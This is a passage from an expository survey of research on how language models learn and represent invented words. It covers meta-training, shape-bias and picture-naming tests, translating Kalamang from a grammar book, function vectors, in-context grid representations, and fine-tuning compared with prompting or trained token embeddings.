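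Other sentences stayed too close to the prompt or made no sense. For "bubbled", Minnow wrote about a boy who looked into a pot and saw that it "bubbled and boiled away". One of the four sentences in the prompt already described a cauldron that bubbled up and boiled away. For "grimm", it took the phrase "previously on grimm" and changed "on" to "in". For "restores", it produced a meaningless phrase that kept repeating the placeholder.

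One set of test words came closer to being new. Each stood for a mixture of two things, such as a cello and a bagpipe, and its example sentences were about one or the other. There were only 33 such words, and the percentages correspond to 18 wins for Minnow against 14 for the untrained model. With the instruction-following version, Minnow lost by 12 to 17. These results don't reliably show a benefit. For the cello-bagpipe, untrained Llama's output described "a small, furry, four-legged creature with a long tail". Minnow's output said that the first movement was one of these, the second a minuet and the third a rondo, which is about music but doesn't use the word as the name of an instrument.

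Finally, the models wrote definitions from a single sentence. In one example, a collector inspects an antique watch and sighs that it is a "swiz", to the seller's disappointment. With the word hidden, Minnow defined it as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". The reference definition was "a deception or trick". Minnow's version leaves out the intention to deceive, which the sentence hardly reveals. GPT-4o rated Minnow's definition better in 39% of comparisons and the untrained model's better in 29%.

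The untrained instruction-following model sometimes did better than Minnow. Given a sentence about lawyers trying to "impeach" the credibility of witnesses, Minnow defined the word as making something more convincing, which is the opposite of its meaning. The untrained model correctly defined it as questioning a witness's credibility.

In this test, the prompts for the untrained models replaced the hidden word with "wug". The models defined it as a small brown creature that lives in trees when the hidden word was "soothing", and as a small furry animal when it was "untrammeled". This was presumably because their pretraining data described Berko's birdlike wug. "Wug" appears in thousands of articles on linguistics, so it is a poor choice of made-up word for testing a language model.

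The oddest definition, "a wug is a wug", came from untrained Llama, but the test item was faulty. The hidden word was "accent", and the example sentence, about a red light that gave a central figure more emphasis, did not contain it. About 12% of the items in that collection, which came from the Oxford Dictionary, had the same problem. Minnow answered "a red light". A program built specially to write definitions gave the dictionary's exact definition, "special importance or significance". It had probably memorised the entry, since the sentence did not contain the word to be defined.

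Nearly all the hidden words in these writing tests were real English words that were almost certainly in Llama's training text. Llama could therefore have guessed the hidden word and written a good sentence or definition from memory. The small models could not have done this, because their training text left out the test words. However, Wang and colleagues tested the small models only on telling words apart.

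### Learning which features matter

Minnow's training repeatedly rewards a model for using earlier sentences. Children seem to develop useful expectations about new nouns without such training. A two- or three-year-old who hears a name for an unfamiliar object will usually extend it to objects of the same shape rather than the same size or texture, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. In a 2002 study, Linda Smith and colleagues spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of categories defined by shape. Afterwards, the children also extended the names of new objects by shape.

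Those children had learned which shape went with each name, and that shape is the kind of feature that matters for names. This second kind of learning, a generalisation about generalisations, is called an overhypothesis. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small language models form overhypotheses from text alone.

The training text consisted of sentences like "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which the three invented adjectives stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. Blickets were always mundi, but their colours and textures varied. The text described 32 kinds of object, with 12 to 16 examples of each. Cacioli made eight versions of the text, including one that scrambled the pattern and one that left out the nouns, and trained 120 models of 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters on them. He chose the hypotheses and the analysis before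 training began.

In 80 of the test's 1,040 items, the model had to choose between two shape words for a noun from its training text, and the models trained on the regular text chose correctly every time. In another 200, the noun was new, and these models scored between 51% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Larger models did no better. Cacioli concluded that the models retrieve trained examples but do not form the general rule.

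That may be true, but the 200 items can't show it, because the model had to choose the shape that belonged to a noun it had never seen, without being given an example. Someone who knows that nouns go with shapes would also score 50%, since they couldn't know what shape a zull is before seeing one. The children in Smith's study, by contrast, could see the object when they heard its name.

In a smaller follow-up that was closer to the children's task, Cacioli put the sentence "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing" in the prompt and then asked about zulls. The correct shape word's average rank among the model's predictions improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the sentence had made the shape word more likely for either noun, much as repetition priming does, without linking a shape to "zull".

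Even this has a simpler explanation than the lack of a general rule. The tokens for the new nouns had never occurred in training, and the models represented them all almost identically. When Cacioli replaced the new nouns' numbers with those of trained nouns, the similarity disappeared. A model that can't distinguish "zull" from another new noun can't attach a shape to just one of them. This is close to Marcus's old problem with "blicket", and a word made of familiar tokens would mostly avoid it.

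The better evidence of shallow learning comes from nouns already familiar to the models. In one version of the text, some nouns had a constant texture instead of a constant shape and appeared in differently worded sentences. When the test kept that wording, the models chose the right texture 98% to 100% of the time. With the noun alone, they chose it only 14% to 24% of the time, well below chance. They had evidently learned which kind of word goes with which sentence pattern, and made little use of the noun.

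The perfect score on trained nouns also needs qualification. Most of the models trained on the regular text could choose the right shape word from two options, but when they could write any word, the right one was never their first choice.

Cacioli points out that the text had very few sentence patterns, which may have encouraged the models to rely on them, and that practice on many different learning tasks might help. Minnow provides such practice. Its small models had to use the earlier sentences to predict well, whereas Cacioli's could often predict well from the sentence pattern alone. But nobody has tested the Minnow models for anything like the shape bias.

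### Invented names for things in pictures

Models that accept images can take a test more like the one for children. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave invented names to 90 pictured objects. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich"; 30 were mixtures, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster; and 30 resembled nothing that exists. The researchers then altered each picture in up to 20 steps by changing the colour or texture, bending the shape, or adding and removing parts. The full set contains 19,176 images.

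The study tested five models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now well behind the best. In the naming test, each prompt contained one picture with its invented name, four similar-looking pictures with ordinary one-word captions, and an altered version of the first picture for the model to name. After seeing the invented name once, models used it for some altered objects. The models that used it most often did so less as the alterations grew.

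The models used the invented name most for the completely new objects and least for the familiar ones. GPT-4o mini was especially likely to keep using the word "chair" for a chair. Models have similar trouble in text when a familiar word is given a new definition, but the answer here is more defensible because the prompt gave the chair another name without ruling out the old one, then asked which name best described the picture. Children also tend to resist a second name for an object they can already name, an effect known as mutual exclusivity.

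The model could answer correctly with the invented name just by matching the altered picture to the original and copying its caption. This is a fair test of whether the model can extend a name to something that looks different, but a weak test of whether it knows what kind of thing the name covers. The researchers therefore also tested whether it knew when the name no longer applies.

In this second test, a model saw the original and one altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same invented name. Thirty people did the same for 800 pairs of pictures, with three people judging each pair. People and models largely agreed about which changes mattered, and the correlation between each model's ratings and the human ratings was between about 0.69 and 0.93. Removing or adding parts lowered the ratings most, followed by bending the shape, while changing the colour made little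 difference to most models. These models therefore do have something like a shape bias for new objects.

But the models extended the names much too far. Halfway through the alterations, people's average rating for objects with missing parts or a bent shape had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. Miller and Gildea described the same overextension in children.

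By the last stage, people also rated new objects about two points lower than familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly depended on whether an object was familiar. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of a familiar category as having an identity that survives changes in appearance, while models mostly track visual similarity. A person knows that a chair with a missing leg is still a chair, but has no such knowledge about an object invented for the experiment.

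Some of the overextension may come from a tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues showed one model, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects and asked whether both could have the same name. The most common rating was 3, but the model answered 6 ("agree") in 30% of cases. A high rating from this model is therefore weak evidence that it has extended a name for a good reason.

### A language from one grammar book

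Translation can test the learning of many new words at once. Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesian Papua, has almost no presence on the web, so although its words are not invented, a language model is very unlikely to have learned them in training. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues created a test in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a bilingual word list and sentences with translations. The word list works like short definitions, and the sentences, of which there are 375 according to *Cartridges* (2025), show the words in use.

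The first results seemed to show that models could learn a language from a book. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for translation into Kalamang, which measure how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a correct one. Tanzer's system scored 45.8, a linguist who worked from reference materials scored 57.0, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1 in 2024. However, *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) says that the models did not match the human in this comparison.

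A grammar book contains both explanations and hundreds of translated examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. Their scores use a stricter scale that also counts matching words, so they are not comparable with the earlier scores.

| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
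|---|---|---|
| No materials | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the book's translated examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Only a word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five example sentences for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book, but on their own they helped less than a plain word list. The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book had a small advantage for translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from how many of the test words appeared anywhere in the prompt. The extra pages may therefore have helped only because they contained more Kalamang words.

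The last row is the most relevant to learning words from their use. For each word in the sentence to be translated, the researchers looked up five of the book's sentences with similar wording. This prompt was less than a hundredth as long as the book but gave a better score for translation into Kalamang. However, a model can also copy whole phrases from such sentences, which raises a score based on matching letters. In *SIEVE*, Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) later reached roughly the same score by training a model on the Kalamang materials as by putting them in its prompt.

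Shaw and colleagues found a similar pattern with Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa. Native speakers helped judge the results. Translated sentences helped the models most, and a grammar alone was not enough. The models were better at conveying the meaning than at writing natural Kanuri. However, the language may not have been completely new to them, since Google Translate had added it in 2024.

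### When explanations do help

Later experiments found that models do use grammatical explanations, although the results above suggest that they ignore them. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) made new languages by enciphering French and Latin. They replaced each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, and sometimes reversed the order of all the letters. This kept word endings regular but prevented the model from recognising the language. Each of the 1,400 test items had its own cipher.

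GPT-4o mini always received the dictionary entries it needed, along with either a grammar excerpt that included translated examples or only those examples. The table shows the percentage of its translations from English that were exactly correct when it worked through each problem in writing. For the last column, the researchers first trained the model on worked solutions in other enciphered versions of French.

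| | Dictionary only | With examples | With grammar excerpt | With excerpt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 0 | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Plural nouns with masculine adjectives | 0 | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| Plural nouns with feminine adjectives | 0 | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| Verb forms | 0 | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Simple Latin sentences | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations clearly helped with simple rules. Examples alone did worse partly because the researchers chose many words whose forms the examples did not show, so the model had to apply a stated rule. In the Kalamang test, by contrast, a model could score well by finding enough of the right words.

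But the untrained model failed when it had to combine several rules. To write a feminine plural, it first had to make the dictionary's masculine adjective feminine, and its accuracy fell from 31% to 3%. Training removed most of this difficulty for languages based on French but did not improve results on Latin. The model had learned to apply explanations like those it had practised on, but not to learn just any language from a description.

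Petty and colleagues then tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on pairs of invented languages. The prompt contained a formal grammar but no example translations. For example, one rule might translate the adjective "rutsal" as "bodnodfuwtad", and another might put the verb at the end of the sentence. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the number of rules grew towards the several thousand that Petty and colleagues think a human language needs.

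Changing the word order made almost no difference. GPT-5's most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the second language, leaving a word untranslated and omitting words. When the second language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, GPT-5 got no sentence exactly right, although the grammar was no harder. It could apply the rules but had trouble keeping track of many unfamiliar words and spelling them.

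The words in Petty's languages don't mean anything. GPT-5 could translate "rutsal" without linking it to a meaning such as "red" or "heavy", because the grammar stated which word should replace it. An accurate translation can therefore be pure substitution, even between languages that no one has used. Testing whether a model has learned what words mean would require asking it something other than how to translate them.

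## How the model represents a new word, and whether it keeps it

Researchers can study what a model does with a new word by looking at its answers and at the numbers its network computes while reading the prompt. The network may build up a representation of the word's meaning, or it may only look back at the definition each time the meaning is needed. A separate question is whether the model retains anything of the word once the prompt is gone.

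### Reading and changing activations

For each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers called an activation. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, each list has 4,096 numbers. Nobody can tell what a list means by looking at it, but researchers can compare lists. If the activations for "farduddle" became more like those for "jump" when the prompt included a definition, the definition would seem to have affected how the model represents the word.

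This evidence would only be correlational, because an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes too. For example, they may set an attention head's output to zero, or copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that the narrowest technical sense of "mechanistic" in this field requires a causal claim, although many people use the word for any study of a model's internals.

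### Function vectors

There is good causal evidence that models represent the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. They gave GPT-J prompts that contained pairs of opposites followed by a new word, and recorded the average output of each attention head at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the pairs no longer illustrated a task, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from the intact prompts. They measured the head's effect as

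P(correct answer with the replacement) − P(correct answer without it).

Only a few heads had a large effect. Todd and colleagues took the ten heads with the largest effects across all the tasks and added up their average outputs for one task. They call the result a function vector.

Todd and colleagues then gave GPT-J a single word with no examples and added the function vector to its activations. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to complete a sentence about what a given word means, it produced the opposite 55% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the vector. It did so almost as often when the sentence called for a synonym. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they tested only words that the model had already got right with ten examples.

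Copying doesn't explain such results. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Spain with Madrid, after which the model has to complete the pair for Japan. The examples help even though the prompt doesn't contain the answer. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues changed the flow of information inside a small Gemma 2 model on five tasks of this kind. They found that the model worked out the task in two steps, first relating the examples to their context and then combining them.

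However, a function vector represents a task, and every word in the task shares it. In the GPT-3 experiment, a function vector might have represented the task of writing an example sentence. The vector would have been the same for "farduddle" and "Burringo", so it could not have carried the meaning of either.

### A map of sixteen words

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) tested whether a prompt can change how a model represents particular words by giving familiar words new roles. In one experiment, they placed 16 words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random in a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 a long sequence of these words, but not the grid itself. Each word in the sequence was next to the previous one in the grid, horizontally or vertically, and the model had to predict a word that could come next.

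As the walk got longer, the predictions improved and the activations changed. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over its recent occurrences, then plotted the averages using the two directions in which they varied most. The plot looked like the grid. They also measured the resemblance with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours in the grid and 0 otherwise. The sum is over all pairs of words, and the energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. The researchers concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

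The new structure did not always replace the old one. Another experiment arranged the days of the week in a ring in the wrong order. The two main directions in the activations still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared only in the next two. With enough text, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the new order. Similarly, in Wang's Stroop experiment, the old meaning of a redefined word still had an effect when the model answered correctly.

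Most of this evidence is correlational, but Park and colleagues also ran a small causal test. They shifted the last word's activation to another word's position on the map and checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. In the grid, the top prediction was a neighbour in 57% of cases when they adjusted two directions, 68% when they adjusted three, and 17% when they changed nothing. They called this result preliminary and only a partial explanation.

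### Whether models use the map

A 2026 reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, gives a simpler explanation. Induction heads predict the word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt. In these walks, that word is always a neighbour of the current one, so a model can make valid predictions without a map.

To test this, the researchers reproduced the grid experiment, in which Llama 3.1 gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words after about 1,000 words. When they switched off the 32 strongest induction heads, this share fell to about 40%. It fell to about 30% when they instead switched off 32 heads that carry information from each token to the next, which induction heads depend on. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random lowered it only to about 85%.

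The map remained when the researchers switched off the induction heads, although the predictions became much worse. It broke down when they switched off the heads that pass on information from the previous token. These heads mix each word's activation with that of the word before, which is always a neighbour on the grid, so neighbours should grow more alike even if the model doesn't use the resemblance. A simple calculation supports this. The researchers gave each of the 16 words a random list of numbers, then added to each list the average of its neighbours' lists. After this one step, a plot of the lists looked like the grid.

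On this view the map is a by-product that plays no part in the model's predictions. The causal test on the original map doesn't rule this out, because shifting the activation for "apple" to the position of "sun" may just make later layers treat the last word as "sun" and look up what followed it. The simpler explanation also leaves something unexplained, since the heads that mix neighbours work from the start of the text but the map becomes clear only much later.

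In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use such a map for anything else. They tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on words arranged in a grid or a line. The models usually chose a valid word when they had to continue the walk directly. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer and the map was just as clear. An induction head would have the same difficulty, because the token just before the answer is no longer a word from the walk.

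In a harder test, the model saw the walk and then pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as moving two rows down the grid, and had to apply the rule to another word. The open models scored about 40% at best on the four-by-four grid. For a rule that moved only one row, a model could score 33% by naming any word that had appeared next to the given one. When Lepori and colleagues told the models the position of every word, some of these models scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The researchers call the representations "inert", meaning that the information is present but the model doesn't use it.

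GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost everything correctly when the prompt stated the layout, and they often recognised that a walk came from a grid when asked to describe it. Lepori and colleagues tested no models released in 2026, so newer ones may do better.

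These results are more worrying for words learned from examples of use than for words learned from a definition. With a definition, the model doesn't have to work out the meaning from examples, just as it didn't have to work out the layout when it was stated.

### Following a definition into a word

The grid experiments used familiar words, and a position in a grid is a very limited kind of meaning. Nobody seems to have published a more direct experiment, which would define an invented word and trace the definition's effects on later occurrences of the word.

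Such an experiment could use the invented verb "vemp", meaning to lend someone else something you are borrowing. A researcher could give a model the definition and the sentence "Ana vemped a ladder to Carl", then record the activations at the last token of "vemped", where information about the whole word usually collects. The researcher could then copy those activations into a run with the same sentence but no definition, and ask the model whether the ladder belongs to Ana. If the model answers "no" more often than it does without the copied activations, they must carry some of the word's meaning. If its answers don't change, the model may have worked out the answer in the first run by using the definition directly, without building up a meaning at the word.

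The same method might distinguish learning from substitution. The researcher could replace the activations for "vemped" with those for "lent". If the model gives the same answers as before to every question, including the one about who owns the ladder, it probably represents "vemp" as no more than "lend".

*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes a related method for grammar. The researchers find activations that affect whether a model treats a familiar noun as singular or plural. They then add new nouns such as "wug" and "wugs" to the model, and copy the corresponding activations between singular and plural prompts to test whether they work the same way for the new words. This test is causal but concerns number rather than meaning, and the model learns the nouns through training rather than from a definition in a prompt.

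### Training a word into the weights

A model does not carry what it represents about a new word into the next conversation. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new text) can store the word more permanently, but the model may not be able to do as much with a word stored this way as with one defined in its prompt.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared putting new information in the prompt with training the model on it. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on conclusions that the text had not stated in that form.

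In the simplest case, the text described invented celebrities. It always put the name before the description for one group, but used both orders for another. The model then had to choose the right name for a description of someone in the first group. With the text in its prompt, it was nearly perfect. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, it got almost none right, because it always chose a name that had come after a description in training.

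Other tests used invented words. In one, the model had to conclude from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Putting such statements in the prompt still worked better than training on them, but by a smaller margin. In another, the model had to combine "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" to conclude that all troff are yomp, choosing among six possible statements. Fine-tuning brought the model above chance, but the prompt worked much better.

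The largest test replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a body of facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects with invented words. "Grud" stood for dog, "abme" for mammal and "rony" for warm-blooded. The facts appeared in 2,200 short documents, which never gave the English equivalents. The model could use them to conclude that abmes include gruds, or that gruds are rony because abmes are. It again answered both kinds of question better with documents in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning, although the prompt held only about an eighth of the documents. When the only fact given about a category was the larger category it belonged to, putting the text in the prompt hardly helped.

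Fine-tuning did better on reversed statements here than it had with the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. For example, if it has learned that eagles have wings, it can associate eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles". A model can also draw many of these conclusions from the form of the sentences alone, so correct answers don't show that it has learned what "grud" means.

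So for reversed and combined statements, models generalise better from text in the prompt than from training on the same text. But Lampinen and colleagues improved the training by having a model write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions from the original text, then adding these to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text often worked as well as or better than putting the original text in the prompt.

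The prompt's advantage also has limits. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense names, performance from the prompt dropped considerably, perhaps because the model had trouble keeping track of many unfamiliar words in a long text. On some questions, a smaller version of Gemini did worse from the prompt than from training. Learning a single definition from a short prompt is much easier.

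### Practising with a definition

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) compared the same two methods on 75 invented pieces of news, with five questions about each. Fifteen were about mathematics, and some of these defined new operations. For example, the "addiplication" of x and y is (x + y) · y, so the answer to one question, the addiplication of 3 and 4, is 28. This is close to the fake arithmetic that nostalgebraist proposed for GPT-3, except that the prompt includes the rule.

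They tested six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest struggled to answer questions even with the news in the prompt. The larger ones answered well from the prompt, but poorly after training on simple statements of the news. Training on paraphrases of the statements helped less than training on questions and answers the model wrote itself. The model made up questions about a news item, answered them with the news in its prompt, and was then trained on 1,024 of these exchanges per item with the news removed. Larger models trained this way almost matched their performance from the prompt in mathematics and programming, but not in the other three subjects.

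When Park and colleagues then put the news back at the start of each training exchange, the model learned almost nothing from the questions and answers. Training changes the weights when a prediction is wrong, and having the news in front of them made the answers easy to predict. The researchers call this contextual shadowing. If it also happens in ordinary training, a textbook that defines a term and then uses it many times may be a poor way to get the term into a model's weights.

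A model's skill at using a prompt can therefore get in the way of lasting learning. In many of the runs, the model also became worse at using the news in its prompt as it got better at answering from its weights, though longer training often fixed this.

### A new entry in the vocabulary

Fine-tuning a model on a new word usually changes how it handles other words too. Neologism learning avoids this by adding one token to the vocabulary and training only its embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent that token when reading it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

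Each training example asked an ordinary question, requested an answer of the kind the new word described, and gave such an answer, for instance a flattering one. None of the examples defined the word. Each word had 2,100 examples, based on 700 questions. Training adjusted the word's embedding to make the desired answers more probable than the model's usual ones.

The table shows how far the model's answers to new questions moved from its usual style towards the style of the training examples. At 100%, the answers matched the examples on average, and above 100% they went further. The other columns show the results when the researchers replaced the new word with a description of it or with the best synonym the model had suggested.

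| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| A refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A single list of numbers was evidently enough to hold most of these meanings, and the rest of the network could use it without being changed itself. This makes it more plausible that a model could represent a newly defined word that compactly, but it doesn't show that a definition in a prompt leads it to do so.

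The low scores for synonyms suggest that the new words did not simply stand in for familiar ones, at least not for any that Gemma listed. Some of the synonyms were strange. For the word that produced single-sentence answers, Gemma's suggestions included "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in the training, also gave much shorter answers when they asked it for "a lack answer".

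The descriptions call for more caution. Gemma answered 12 questions about each new word, and Gemini turned its answers into a single instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for the word that produced "like", Gemini based its instruction on how often Gemma used "like" in its answers. The same may have happened with other words, since a short or flattering style is visible in the answers themselves. But Gemma did describe some words directly, for example defining the word for wrong answers as a lack of understanding of the prompt.

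The comparison with prompts gave mixed results. With ten examples of a kind of answer in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well, but Gemma did far worse than it had with a trained word. In another experiment, Gemma's answers were short 92% of the time with five examples in the prompt, compared with 74% with a trained word. The trained word worked better for a less obvious quality, answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, succeeding 67% of the time compared with 28% for the examples. When the researchers asked for short answers that contained many numbers and also had this quality, the trained words had a combined score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the examples.

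A trained embedding lasts as long as someone keeps the file. But in this version of the method the model can only read the new word, because the researchers did not add it to the tokens that the model can write. GPT-3, by contrast, could write "farduddles" in a fitting sentence but could not keep the word. Styles of answering are also a special kind of meaning, so it is not yet known how well an embedding could hold the meaning of "vemp", which concerns three people and who owns what.

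### Saved notes and memory features

A chatbot may still be able to use a word that a user explained last week, even though nobody has trained the model since. Many chat products have a memory feature that saves notes from a conversation, or searches earlier conversations for relevant passages, and adds the text to a later prompt. The model then processes the definition again as if the user had just typed it.

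In this case the system keeps the word only in the note, outside the network, so deleting the note removes the word. The note works like the card beside the plate of the woman with amnesia, except that the software supplies it every time. This may be good enough for most practical purposes, and the experiments with Gemini and Qwen suggest that a definition in the prompt is often more useful than one the model has learned by simple fine-tuning.

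But a note can fail in ways that a definition in the same conversation cannot. The software may not save it, or may not find it when the word comes up again. If the model writes the note itself, it may also shorten the definition. If it saves "vemp: to lend", every later conversation starts with "lend" in place of the full definition, and the model will wrongly conclude that Ana owns the ladder, even if it understood the original explanation well.

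Anyone testing whether a deployed system has kept a word should therefore report what information the system had available. A tester could explain "vemp" in one conversation and ask about the ladder in another, once with memory switched on and once with it off. Reading the saved note would help the tester tell whether an error came from the note or from the model's use of it.

An invented word can also get into a model's weights by accident. The GPT-3 paper has been public since 2020, and many people have quoted its example sentences, so the training data of current models very probably includes the word "farduddle". A model that can define it in a new conversation, with no notes, may have learned it in training. Anyone who wants to repeat OpenAI's experiment today needs new words.
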